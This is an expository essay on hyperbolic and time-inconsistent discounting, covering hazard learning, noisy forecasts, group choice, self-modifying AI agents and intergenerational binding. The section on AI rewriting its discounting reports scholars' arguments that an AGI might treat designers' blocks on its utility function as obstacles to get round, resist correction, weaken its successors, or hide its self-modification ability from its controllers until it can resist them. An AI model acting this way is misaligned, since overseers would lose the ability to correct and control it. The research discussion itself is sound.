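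Some agents with hyperbolic weights have no error to correct. Suppose an agent has no pure time preference and weights a reward only by the chance that the reward will still be available. If the reward is lost at a constant hazard rate λ, it survives to time t with probability e^(−λt), so an agent that knows λ will discount exponentially.

Now suppose the agent does not know λ. It thinks low risks are more likely than high ones, and its beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which has density (1/k) · e^(−λ/k). To find the expected chance of survival, it averages over all possible risks:

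∫ (1/k) · e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. As with the Treasury's uncertain discount rate, the low values dominate the average at long delays.

Peter Sozou published this derivation in 1998 and concluded that such an agent would reverse its preferences. Ahmed points out that it would not, because it learns. If the reward has lasted until time T, that is evidence that the risk is low. Each possible λ now has its earlier density multiplied by e^(−λT), so the agent's beliefs are again exponential, with the mean reduced to k/(1 + kT). The chance of lasting a further s periods is then

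1 / (1 + ks/(1 + kT)) = (1 + kT)/(1 + k(T + s)).

The numerator is the same for every future date, and each date's denominator is the one the agent used at the start. All the weights have grown by the same factor, so the ranking of plans has not changed.

The earlier hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 planned to wait for 110 dollars on day 31, then took 100 dollars on day 30. Suppose its weights had come from an unknown risk common to both payments. By day 30 its estimate of the risk would have fallen from 0.2 to about 0.03 per day. The 110 dollars would then be worth 110 × 7/7.2 = 106.9 dollars, which is more than 100, so the agent would wait as planned.

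This agent is time-consistent, but neither stationary nor time-invariant. Ahmed finds this pattern hard to justify as a pure time preference, since he sees no reason why having lived longer should make anyone care more about their future. When the discounting comes from risk, there is a good reason, because having survived longer is evidence that the risk is lower.

An observer could easily misread the agent's behaviour. If every new offer carries its own unknown risk, the agent will discount each one steeply, whatever it has learned about earlier offers. Someone who made it new offers on different days would see the textbook preference reversal, even though the agent never abandons a reward it has already decided to wait for.

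Learning can also make an agent less patient. In the marshmallow experiments, children could have a larger treat if they waited for the experimenter to come back, but nobody told them how long that would take. Callender cites Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable's argument that settling for the smaller treat is often rational in these circumstances. He thinks much of the apparent impatience among poor people has a similar explanation. If meals and lodging are uncertain and death rates are high, steep hyperbolic discounting may be the best policy, so we should ask about people's circumstances before trying to correct their preferences.

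### Patient agents with noisy forecasts

In the hazard model, the agent does not know whether it will get the reward. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, consider a perfectly patient agent that knows it will get the reward but not how good it will be. When the agent imagines a future reward, it gets a signal, s, equal to the true value plus random noise. The variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay.

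A sensible agent doesn't take a noisy signal at face value. It combines the signal with what it already knows about rewards of that kind, which have mean μ and some variance. Its best estimate is

μ + D(t) · (s − μ), with D(t) = 1/(1 + αt),

where α is the variance of the noise at a delay of one period, divided by the variance of the rewards. If μ is zero, the agent on average multiplies the true value of a reward by D(t). It therefore acts as if it discounted hyperbolically, although it cares about all dates equally. Gabaix and Laibson compare it to a driver who sees a pothole ahead, takes it for a small one and brakes too late. The driver cares about the impact but has misjudged its size.

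Unlike the agent facing an unknown risk, this agent changes its mind. With α = 0.2 and rewards of 100 and 110 units of utility on days 30 and 31, its estimates match, on average, the values that the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 gave to the two payments. It will therefore tend to prefer the later reward on day 0 but take the earlier one on day 30, when it sees the first reward clearly but the second still with some noise. The agent is not inconsistent in the strict sense, because it has learned something in the meantime.

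The agent also does not want to bind itself. If its beliefs about rewards in general are correct, it cannot predict which way its estimates will move, and it knows that its later estimates will be better. Precommitment would only stop it from using them. The remedy for this kind of discounting is better forecasting, since the discounting would disappear if the agent were fully informed. For the same reason, Gabaix and Laibson conclude that it has no bearing on what the agent ought to do.

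The theory predicts that people will seem more patient in areas they know well and when they have time to think. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study in which monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10 percent per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly discounted at all over the same delays in a task that resembled foraging. Noisy forecasts cannot explain why some people in the experiments by Beshears and colleagues chose to restrict their own withdrawals for no extra interest, since an agent whose only problem was poor foresight would have no reason to do that.

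### Acting for people who discount at different rates

A government or a machine that acted for all of us might not be able to discount at a constant rate, even if each of us did. Suppose it serves two people with yearly discount factors of 0.99 and 0.90 and gives them equal weight. It then weights a benefit t years away by the average of 0.99^t and 0.90^t.

| Years from now | Average weight | Fall over the following year |
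|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 0.627 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 0.391 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 0.305 | 1.1% |

The rate falls towards the lower of the two, here the patient person's 1 percent, as it does with Alice's memories and character traits. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight is exactly 1/(1 + t), which is the hyperbola with k = 1.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give an example of the resulting reversal. Constantine's daily discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8, and they choose the option with the higher combined discounted value. Ten units each today are worth 20, while 15 units each tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they choose the 10. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they choose the 15.

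Jackson and Yariv prove that if people have different discount factors, any rule for combining their preferences into a collective utility function will be time-inconsistent, provided that it respects unanimous preferences and does not simply follow one person. This result is not limited to rules that add up utilities. They also had laboratory subjects choose on behalf of groups whose members discounted at different rates. Three quarters of these planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent. Jackson and Yariv suggest that a single person may be inconsistent for the same reason, if they have competing motives with different degrees of patience.

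However, Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, showed that a group can keep to its plans if time invariance, which Jackson and Yariv also include in their definition of consistency, is not required. To do this, the planner has to multiply each person's influence by that person's discount factor every year. In the example with factors of 0.99 and 0.90, the patient person's share of the influence starts at 50 percent and rises to 72 percent after ten years and 95 percent after thirty.

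Millner and Heal argue that this is often the fairer choice, though it may look unfair. They imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives them half each. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha does not. Ten years later, a planner who again gave the sisters equal weight would want to take money from Bertha and give it to Ada. A time-consistent planner would leave them alone, because Ada has already had her share. Millner and Heal think time invariance may describe decisions between generations better, since a new group of people is then making the decisions.

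*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies the problem to AI systems that pursue several objectives or serve several people. In its example, an agent chooses between work and play at each step. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, while work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

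| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays once and plans to work from then on. At the next step it faces the same choice and makes the same plan, so it plays forever and gets the worst outcome in the table.

Pitis proves that no method of combining objectives can avoid this in general if it uses only the agent's current situation. When discount factors may differ, no such method can produce a combined preference that satisfies the axioms of expected utility, remains time-consistent, gives every objective some influence, and is indifferent whenever all the objectives are. The agent has to remember something about its past, and one extra number per objective, a weight, is enough. At each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's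 discount factor, which is essentially the rule in Millner and Heal's paper. After the first round of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, and the agent now prefers to start working.

Pitis is uneasy about this solution because the preferences of the first moment determine everything that follows. An AI system that served several generations would carry out the wishes of the first. He proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the agent keeps a fraction η of its inherited weights at each step and takes the rest from current preferences.

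He tests this in a version of the example where preferences gradually shift towards an occasional day of play. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 to the first self. With η = 0.98, it plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays at every tenth step, which is worth 3.198. The first self loses almost nothing by letting later preferences count in this case, because it discounts the distant future so heavily. With η = 0, the value to the first self is 2.635.

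The difficulty would disappear if there were one correct discount rate for everyone, as those who argue for zero believe. Pitis raises the possibility of an objective time preference and leaves the question open. An agent that adopted one could combine people's other preferences without conflict over time, but it would have to overrule what people want whenever they discount at a different rate.

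## Would an AI rewrite its own discounting, and into what?

An AI system with access to its own code might be able to look up its discount function and edit it. People can't do this, though they can train themselves to wait. Such a system could decide what its later selves will want, instead of planning around them or restricting them.

An argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives one reason to expect an AI to rewrite its own discounting. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued that a self-improving system will look for every weakness that others could exploit, including those nobody is exploiting yet, and will remove them if it can do so without giving up too much. Hyperbolic discounting is such a weakness, since a trader can profit from the preference reversals it causes. But in *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro also predicted that almost all such systems will protect their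 utility functions from change, because a system that comes to pursue something else will do badly by its present standards.

These predictions are compatible for a hyperbolic agent if it cares about what happens on particular dates, and not about the text of its own code. They seem to conflict because the agent can't remove the weakness without changing how it values things. But its formula weights a benefit by its delay, so if the formula stays the same, the agent's ranking of outcomes on fixed dates will change as time passes. The agent has to change the formula to keep that ranking, so it has the same reason to rewrite its discounting that an exponential agent has to leave its discounting alone.

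### Which agents would change themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent would want to change itself. In their model, an agent can replace its own utility function at any step. What it does depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. Its best move is to adopt a function that gives everything the highest score.
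- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes it will go on acting as it does now whatever it changes. It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent also judges by its present utility function, and it correctly predicts how its modified self would act. Everitt and colleagues prove that it will only make changes that leave its later actions optimal by its original standard.

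The proof assumes a constant discount factor, so if a realistic agent doesn't modify itself, its successors will rank plans as it does. With hyperbolic discounting, they will rank plans differently. The same reasoning then implies that the agent has reason to modify itself, because otherwise its decisions will be made by successors who want something else.

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, reach this conclusion for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a human's. They start from an exception that Omohundro allowed, in which a system might add a taste for retaliation to its utility function and show this to its rivals so that they believe its threats. They suggest that an agent with inconsistent preferences can likewise treat its later selves as other agents, whose behaviour would improve if it changed its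 utility function.

According to *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), an agent usually gains from changing its utility function only if others can at least partly observe the change, and an AGI that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would probably leave its utility function alone. But even an all-powerful hyperbolic agent would have a reason to change its discounting, because the change would directly affect its later self's choices, whether or not anyone observed it.

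### What time consistency allows

The agent has many consistent discount functions to choose from. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that may have a completely different set of weights at every step. Write d(k, t) for the weight that it gives, at step k, to a reward at step t. Their main theorem is that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number α_k such that

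d(k, t) = α_k · d(1, t), for every t from k onwards.

In words, each later set of weights must be a multiple of the first set over the dates that remain.

This is enough because, as with exponential weights, a common factor leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.

Suppose we offer an agent a choice between rewards on two future dates, sized so that it is indifferent at step 1. A consistent agent must still be indifferent at step k. Otherwise we could slightly raise the reward it likes less at step k, and it would prefer that reward at step 1 but still reject it at step k. So the ratio between the two dates' discount weights must be the same at both steps. This holds for every pair of dates, so all the weights must have changed by the same factor.

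The first set of weights can therefore have any shape, as long as each weight stays tied to its calendar date. Strotz's constant rate follows only if the weights must also depend on delay alone.

### Why the agent would write today's weights

An agent deciding how to rewrite its discounting judges the options by its present weights, and by that standard it can't do better than to pass those weights on. A successor that applies them, or any positive multiple of them, will carry out today's best plan in any environment. Any other set of weights has a different ratio between at least two dates, so for some pair of rewards on those dates, the successor would prefer the one that the agent ranks lower today.

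Demski (2012) wrote in *A hypothesis concerning discounting* that a hyperbolic agent that could modify itself perfectly "would fix its hyperbola to a specific point in time". This is date-anchored discounting, with the moment of the rewrite as the anchor. Miller and Yampolskiy give the formula for k = 1. Before the rewrite, a benefit t periods away has weight 1/(1 + t). Afterwards it has weight 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of periods since the rewrite. As time passes, t falls and m rises by the same amount, so the weight of any given date never changes.

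Demski described another way out, in which the agent settles on a constant discount rate and its present self accepts that later selves will be as impatient as it is. This too would be consistent, and Demski suspected that people can settle on almost any rate this way. But a hyperbolic agent has a reason to refuse, because successors with a constant rate would make mistakes by its own standards.

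Suppose an agent with k = 1 per year gave its successors a constant factor of δ = 0.9. The agent now prefers 100 units in year 1 (which it values at 50) to 120 in year 2 (40). The successor would wait for the 120, because in year 1 it would value the 120 at 108. The agent also now prefers 105 units in year 101 (1.03) to 100 in year 100 (0.99). The successor would take the 100, because in year 100 it would value the 105 at only 94.5. A lower δ would correct the first mistake but make the successor even less patient in year 100, and a higher δ would correct the second but make it even more patient in year 1.

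A constant rate makes sense for an agent that also wants its discounting to look the same from every date, a property Halevy called time invariance. The trader in Ahmed's argument gives the agent no reason to want this, because weights tied to calendar dates protect it from him just as well as a constant rate does.

(Demski proposed the idea partly to explain why people seem to discount less hyperbolically as they grow up, and admitted in the comments that the evidence for this was doubtful. The argument about self-modifying agents doesn't depend on it.)

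### What the agent becomes

If a quasi-hyperbolic agent fixes its weights, the ones that remain when the next period arrives are βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Dividing them by βδ gives 1, δ, δ² and so on, which is exponential discounting. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 per day, the agent discounts tomorrow by 41 percent when it makes the rewrite, but from tomorrow on it will discount each following day by only 1 percent. Like the founder who could dictate to later generations, the agent favors its own present but prevents its later selves from favoring theirs in the same way.

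A hyperbolic agent never becomes exponential. Suppose it fixed its weights τ years ago. Like the agent that had survived an unknown risk for that long, it now gives a benefit s years away the weight

1 / (1 + k′s), with k′ = k/(1 + kτ).

This is still a hyperbola, but k′ shrinks as the agent ages. For k = 1 per year, the results are:

| Years since the rewrite | k′ | Weight of a benefit one year away | Delay that halves a benefit's value |
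|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 year |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 10 years |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 years |

An agent that never rewrote itself would stay in the top row for its whole life. The rewritten agent eventually becomes more patient than any exponential discounter, because the self that fixed the weights gave almost the same weight to one distant year as to the next.

Moghimi and colleagues show how to build such an agent by combining exponential discounters. An even mix of discount factors γ between 0 and 1 gives the hyperbola with k = 1, so a program can estimate values for a range of γ and combine them. If it gives each discounter the same influence at every step, it keeps changing its plans. To anchor the weights, it must adjust each discounter's influence every year by Millner and Heal's rule for groups. The discounters with γ above 0.9 start with 10 percent of the influence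 and have 65 percent after nine years.

Moghimi and colleagues compared the two versions on 50 Atari video games, using a hyperbolic discount function for both. The anchored version did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18 percent and a mean of 40 percent. It also did considerably better than an agent that could see the time but still reset its weights, so the gain did not come merely from knowing the time.

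The researchers fixed the weights in these experiments, so the results show that anchoring is practical, but not that an agent would choose it. Moghimi and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn their own time preferences by adjusting the influence of each part. The preferences such an agent learned would depend on how it scored the adjustments. If it scored them by the weights it started with, it would have no reason to change those weights except to anchor them.

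### The date of the rewrite

Two identical hyperbolic agents that rewrite themselves in different years will have permanently different preferences. Suppose both discount with k = 1 per year, and each can choose either 100 units in year 60 or 150 units in year 70.

| Weights fixed in | Value of 100 in year 60 | Value of 150 in year 70 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 100/61 = 1.64 | 150/71 = 2.11 | Wait for the 150 |
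| Year 41 | 100/20 = 5 | 150/30 = 5 | Indifferent |
| Year 50 | 100/11 = 9.09 | 150/21 = 7.14 | Take the 100 |

Each agent is consistent and will keep to its choice. They disagree because one still discounts from the standpoint of year 0 and the other from that of year 50, when year 60 looked close. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one moment to another.

This matters for software because software is easy to copy. If an AI system made a copy of itself and the copy rewrote its discounting fifty years after the original did, the two could not count on each other to carry out the same plans. They could still trade. If the original rewrote itself in year 0, it values a unit in year 70 at 0.86 of a unit in year 60, while the copy values it at only 0.52, so both would gain if the copy sold its year-70 units to the original for 0.7 year-60 units each. They could also act jointly and stay consistent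 over time by permanently fixing how much each agent's weights count, since a sum of date-anchored weights is itself date-anchored.

Copies with quasi-hyperbolic discounting would mostly avoid the problem. One that rewrote itself in year 0 and one that did so in year 50 would use the same factor δ to compare year 60 with year 70. They would disagree only about how much the later copy should favour itself up to its own rewrite.

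Miller and Yampolskiy point out that even copies that rewrote themselves at the same moment could later disagree, because their clocks may differ. Under relativity, less time passes for a fast traveller than for someone who stays at home. Suppose a copy leaves just after the rewrite, travels at 99.5 percent of the speed of light, and returns fifty years later by the home clock and five years later by its own. Both copies are then offered 100 units in ten years or 150 in twenty. The copy at home has m = 50 and chooses the 150, which it values at 2.11, against 1.64 for the 100. The traveller has m = 5 and chooses the 100, which it values at 6.25, against 5.77 for the 150.

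The copies could prevent this by agreeing in advance to count time by the home clock wherever they were. Miller and Yampolskiy's point still shows that an agent with date-anchored weights depends on its clock in a way that an exponential agent does not. Someone who tampered with the clock could make the agent more or less patient.

### Rewriting compared with outside binding

An agent that binds its later selves with locks and penalties has to decide now what they may do. If it changes their preferences instead, they can still respond to anything they learn. In the earlier example, savings are worth 10 units in old age, 6 if spent in an ordinary year and 30 if spent in an emergency, and next year's self, with β = 0.5, would spend them in either case. If the agent rewrites its discounting so that next year's self weights old age equally with its own present, that self will keep the savings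 in an ordinary year and spend them in an emergency.

| Chance of an emergency | Complete lock | 20 percent penalty | Rewritten discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 11.4 | 12 |
| 1 in 4 | 10 | 13.5 | 15 |

The figures in the last column are the highest today's self could get from any arrangement, because the later self does exactly what today's self would want in each case. Today's self doesn't need to list possible emergencies in advance or find anyone to enforce the rules.

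The later self also has no wish to undo the rewrite because, unlike a saver who wants to withdraw locked-away money, it agrees with the plan. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues supports this. Their model has a constant discount factor but lets utility depend on the date, so it can represent any date-anchored weights over a finite lifetime. A realistic agent with such weights will not change itself again in any way that makes its later actions worse by those weights.

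*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) challenges a related claim, that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, on the grounds that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. This is a good defence of the hyperbolic agent that planned to wait for 110 dollars but takes 100 dollars on day 30, because by then it no longer wants to wait. The defence is weaker on day 0, when the agent still wants its later self to wait. If it could rewrite its discounting then and didn't, it would be passing up a means to a goal it still had.

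The timing argument also implies that a rewritten agent could later drop its new weights without breaking any rule of rationality. That may be right, but Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't rely on any such rule. It concerns what an agent will do if it uses its current utility function to choose every action, including changes to itself.

The stability of a rewrite is a drawback if the original weights were a mistake. The rewritten agent can respond to new facts but has no reason to accept new values, and Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a more general danger. An agent that controls how it learns and which changes to itself it accepts can keep performing well in the short term while corrections have less and less effect on it.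 A rewrite that touched only the discount weights would leave the agent's ability to learn intact, but an agent that wants its weights to last also has a motive to refuse later edits.

### What could prevent or delay a rewrite

An agent must first notice that it has a problem. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* gives the example of an agent with k = 1 that can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1. At the next step it can exercise, for a reward of −16, and at the step after that it enjoys the benefits, for a reward of 30. At either of the first two steps, it can instead go home, for a reward of 0.

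At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent wants to carry it out. Once it has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. An agent that had fixed its weights at the start would value exercising at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 and would exercise.

| Agent | What it does | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Buys the membership, then goes home | −1 |
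| Sophisticated | Goes home at once | 0 |
| Rewrites its discounting at the start | Buys the membership and exercises | 1 |

The sophisticated agent would give up as much as 1 unit to rewrite its discounting. The naive agent would gain twice as much from the rewrite but would give up nothing for it, because it wrongly expects to exercise anyway. Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent likewise sees no reason to change itself, because it mispredicts its later behaviour. An agent therefore has a motive to rewrite its later selves only if it can predict them fairly accurately.

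An agent that sees the problem may still put off solving it. Suppose a rewrite lowers the agent's utility by 10 units in the year it happens and raises it by 1 unit in every year after that. The agent will live for a hundred years and has β = 0.5 and δ = 1. By its present weights, rewriting this year means a loss of 10, while rewriting next year means a loss of only 5, plus 0.5 for the year of gains it would miss, so it prefers to leave the rewrite to next year's self. If every self expects the next one to do it, the agent never does it.

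Under consistent planning, an agent correctly predicts its own delays and so rewrites itself within the first ten years. Waiting reduces the burden of the rewrite by 5 units but loses 0.5 units a year, so no self will accept a longer delay. The agent would act at once only if the burden were less than 1 unit, the amount the rewrite saves in a year. The burden may be that low for software that can edit itself in moments, but it could be much higher for an agent that first had to study its own code in detail, as Omohundro expects.

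A hyperbolic agent that delays the rewrite also ends up with different discount weights, because it anchors them to a later date. In the example with rewards in years 60 and 70, the self in year 0 wants the agent to wait for the reward of 150 in year 70. The agent will wait if it makes the rewrite before year 41, but not if it makes it later.

Miller and Yampolskiy describe a case where an AI might sensibly delay changing its preferences for a short time. Because the universe is expanding, some distant resources move permanently out of reach every moment, so a newly powerful AGI might start collecting them before taking even a few nanoseconds to work on its own preferences. This delay would do almost no harm, since selves a few nanoseconds apart have nearly identical weights, but the agent might keep postponing the change because it always has something more urgent to do.

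Miller and Yampolskiy give several other reasons why an AGI might not rewrite itself:

- Its designers may have blocked changes to its utility function. Omohundro doubts that such barriers would hold for long, because a capable system would treat them as problems to solve. It might, for example, build another program to do the calculations that it could not do itself.
- It may dislike changing itself, or find that the change would interfere with its other goals.
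- It may have an easier way to control its later selves. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could deliberately make its successor less intelligent or less well informed, so that the successor would trust the old plan more than its own judgment. They admit that this is dangerous, since such a successor might make other decisions badly.
- It may hide its ability to modify itself from the people who control it until it is strong enough to resist them.

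They also argue that an agent cannot simply be content for its later selves to choose differently. Its utility function, they say, includes by definition everything it cares about, so it could be content with a later self's choice only if that function ranked the choice as highly as the agent's own plan. This is true of an agent that cares only about a discounted sum of rewards. But an agent could also care about letting its later selves make their own decisions, and that wish, as part of its utility function, might outweigh what it could gain from a rewrite.

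### Weights with an infinite sum

The argument that today's weights are the best ones to write assumes that the agent has a best plan. A hyperbolic agent with an endless future may not have one, because the sum of the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on grows without limit. The sum is about 5.2 over the first hundred years and 14.4 over the first million.

The agent should accept a plan that gives up 1 unit a year for a thousand years and then gains 0.001 units a year forever, because the sacrifice has a finite value, about 7.5, and the gain has an infinite one. Yet the gain would take more than 10^3000 years to make up for the loss. If two plans both produce gains forever, each can have infinite value, and the agent then cannot rank them by their totals. Date-anchoring does not help, because the weights that remain after any number of years still add up to infinity.

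There are several ways to keep the total discounted reward finite. When the discount weights have an infinite sum, Lattimore and Hutter's theorem covers only environments where rewards eventually fade fast enough to keep the total finite. They also mention a slightly steeper curve, 1/(1 + kt)^b with b above 1, whose weights have a finite sum. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives its agent a fixed lifetime. This keeps the total finite and the agent consistent, but the agent is indifferent to anything that happens after its lifetime ends.

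Moghimi and colleagues cap the discount factor from one period to the next. With k = 1 per year and a cap of 0.99, the weights follow the hyperbola for 98 years and then fall by 1 percent a year forever. An agent that anchored these weights would become an exponential discounter, but only after about a century.

An agent that already has a finite lifetime, a steeper curve or a ceiling can anchor its weights as before. An agent with the plain hyperbola and an endless future must first choose one of these remedies, and its original discounting can't settle the choice because it doesn't rank endless plans. Even ceilings of 0.99 and 0.999 lead to very different decisions about the distant future.

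## Which later selves and generations gain from binding

An agent binds its later selves because it prefers the result by its present weights, but the later selves, who are subject to it, may like it less. Strotz posed this problem with a family of brothers who take turns dividing the income of an estate.

Suppose there are three brothers, the oldest living brother dies each year, and the estate yields 120 a year. Utility is logarithmic, and whoever heads the family gives his own utility twice the weight of anyone else's. In the first year the eldest takes 60 and gives the others 30 each. In the second year the middle brother will take 80 and leave the youngest 40. The eldest cares about the two of them equally and would rather they had 60 each. He can arrange this with an irrevocable trust that transfers 20 from the middle brother to the youngest.

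The eldest can defend the trust by saying that he favours neither of the other two. The middle brother can answer that the eldest took half the income when it was his own turn. Strotz saw no neutral way to settle such a dispute. Economists often defend consumer sovereignty, the principle that consumers should get what they choose. Strotz concluded that this principle has no meaning for choices over time, because a person is a different consumer at each date and none of these consumers has a better claim to decide than the others. He compared a man who sells himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure to a nation that votes itself into a dictatorship.

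We can still ask who gains and who loses by their own rankings. The trust only moves income from one brother to another, but a rule about saving may benefit even a self that has to obey it, because later selves have to obey it too.

### The selves in between

The hyperbolic agent with 110 units and three days to live is in the same position as the brothers. If its first self holds the second to the original plan, the first gains about half a unit and the second loses about half a unit, measured by the second self's own weights.

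The second self can also gain if the life is longer. Suppose an agent with k = 1 per year and logarithmic utility has 100 units to consume over ten years and earns no interest.

| Year | Consumption if every self is free | Consumption if the agent fixes its weights in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.1 | 34.1 |
| 2 | 23.3 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 15.7 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
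| 10 | 0.4 | 3.4 |

The selves in years 2, 3 and 4 consume less than they would if free, and every self from year 5 on consumes more. The self in year 2 would prefer to keep favouring its own present, but it also thinks later selves would spend too fast, and the fixed weights stop them. By its original ranking, the whole arrangement is as good as 7 percent more savings. In the three-day case, the last self had no decision to make, so the second self gave up its freedom and gained nothing.

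### Generations that have to obey the founder

In the Phelps–Pollak model with δ = 0.9, β = 0.5 and logarithmic utility, each generation saves 0.818 of its wealth when free to choose, but a founder who could bind its successors would make them all save 0.9. For the second generation, the first to be bound, the earlier formula for the value of a common saving share gives −17.4 if everyone saves 0.9 and −18.4 if everyone saves 0.818. The second generation therefore prefers the founder's rule to letting every generation choose.

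The second generation would like an exemption even better. For each arrangement, the table shows the change in inheritance that this generation would consider equally good.

| Second generation saves | Later generations save | Equivalent change in inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.818 | 0.818 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | +20% |
| 0.818 | 0.9 | +24% |
| 0.9 | 0.818 | −3% |

Obeying the rule costs the second generation about 3 percent of its inheritance, but that generation gains far more from its successors' obedience. The third generation does better still, because the second leaves it 10 percent more than a generation not bound by the rule would. Each later generation that obeys adds another 10 percent.

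The gains from binding, like those from a common saving rate, depend on counting each generation's concern for its descendants. Generations two to eight all consume less than they would if every generation were free, and the second consumes 45 percent less. Consumption is higher only from the ninth generation on.

The second generation also stops supporting binding if β is small enough. With δ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.012. At β = 0.01, a free generation would save only 8 percent of its wealth, but the founder would still impose 90 percent, because that share depends on δ alone. The second generation would rather leave every generation free than accept that share, though it would accept a common share of 45 percent. The third generation gains even when β is below the threshold. At β = 0.01, it inherits almost eleven times what a free second generation would have left it.

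### Present bias without selfishness

Fels and Zeckhauser showed that β can be below 1 because people care about their descendants' total welfare and not only their descendants' consumption. A founder therefore can't justify binding its heirs by citing a β below 1 as proof that they are selfish.

Suppose parents give their own consumption a weight of 1, and give the total welfare of the generation t steps ahead a weight of γα^t. Galperti and Strulovici, in *Pure Altruism and Time Inconsistency*, show that the resulting weights on consumption are quasi-hyperbolic, with

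β = γ/(1 + γ) and δ = (1 + γ)α.

Fels and Zeckhauser's model with γ = 1 and α = 0.45 gives the familiar β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. Since β = γ/(1 + γ) is always below 1, these parents must favour themselves to some extent.

β can come close to 1, but only if parents hardly care about distant descendants directly. With δ still at 0.9, a β of 0.9 requires γ = 9 and α = 0.09. The children's welfare then has a weight of 0.81 and the grandchildren's only 0.07. Almost all the parents' concern for their grandchildren now comes from caring about their children, who care about the grandchildren in turn. In the limit parents care directly about their children alone, and the conflict between generations disappears.

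Galperti and Strulovici (2017), in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, derive present bias without assuming a particular formula. They assume only that each generation is better off, other things equal, when any later generation has higher welfare, and that all generations have the same preferences. They describe a grandmother who thinks her son should leave more to his daughter, because she counts the daughter's welfare twice and he counts it once. But in his place, she would keep as much for herself as he does.

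Galperti and Strulovici conclude that this kind of inconsistency is not irrational, which weakens the usual case for paternalism. The grandmother can't justify binding her son by claiming that he is making a mistake. But she can propose a rule that applies to all of them, and he may accept it because he too would like his daughter to leave more to her own children than she will choose to.

Nesje (2022), in *Cross-Dynastic Intergenerational Altruism*, finds a similar pattern among people who care about other families' children. Suppose each generation in two families gives a weight of 0.6 to its own children's welfare and 0.3 to the other family's. A person's own grandchildren then get a weight of 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45, because the person also cares about the other family's children, who in turn care about those grandchildren. Within the family, the discount factor is 0.6 for the first generation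 and 0.75 for the second, then rises towards 0.9.

In Nesje's model, each family saves too little for its children because it ignores the benefit to the other family, which also cares about them. If the families agreed to save for all the children they care about, each generation would apply a constant discount factor of 0.9 and would not disagree with its heirs. This agreement is between people alive at the same time and doesn't require anyone to bind a later generation.

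### When the author favours the future

In all these models, each generation replaces the last without overlap. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2011) let generations overlap in *How intergenerational disagreement constraints government intervention*, and the overlap can reverse who gains from binding.

Everyone in the model lives for two periods, first young and then old. People care about their children's welfare but not their parents'. In each period, a new government maximises a weighted sum of the welfare of the young and the old. If δ = 0.9 between generations and the young and old are weighted equally, the consumption of today's old has a weight of 1, because nobody else cares about it. The consumption of the next period's old has a weight of 1.9, because they are today's young and their parents also care about them.

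Adding the weights on young and old gives total consumption a weight of 2.9 today and 3.61 next period, after which the weight falls by 10 percent each period. These are quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 1.38, so the government is future-biased, although no individual in the model is inconsistent about future generations.

With logarithmic utility, each government saves 92.6 percent of society's wealth but would like all later governments to save 90 percent. It would also like them to give the old 53 percent of consumption, but they will choose to give 34 percent. If one government could write its wishes into a constitution, the people alive at the time would gain. The table compares the constitution's effect on later generations with that of the founder's rule in the Phelps–Pollak model. As before, each figure is the change in wealth that a generation would consider as good as the constitution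 or rule.

| | Present bias (founder's rule, β = 0.5) | Future bias (overlapping generations) |
|---|---|---|
| People who make the rule | +24% | +11% |
| First generation born under it | +20% | +8% |
| Second | +32% | +5% |
| Third | +45% | +2% |
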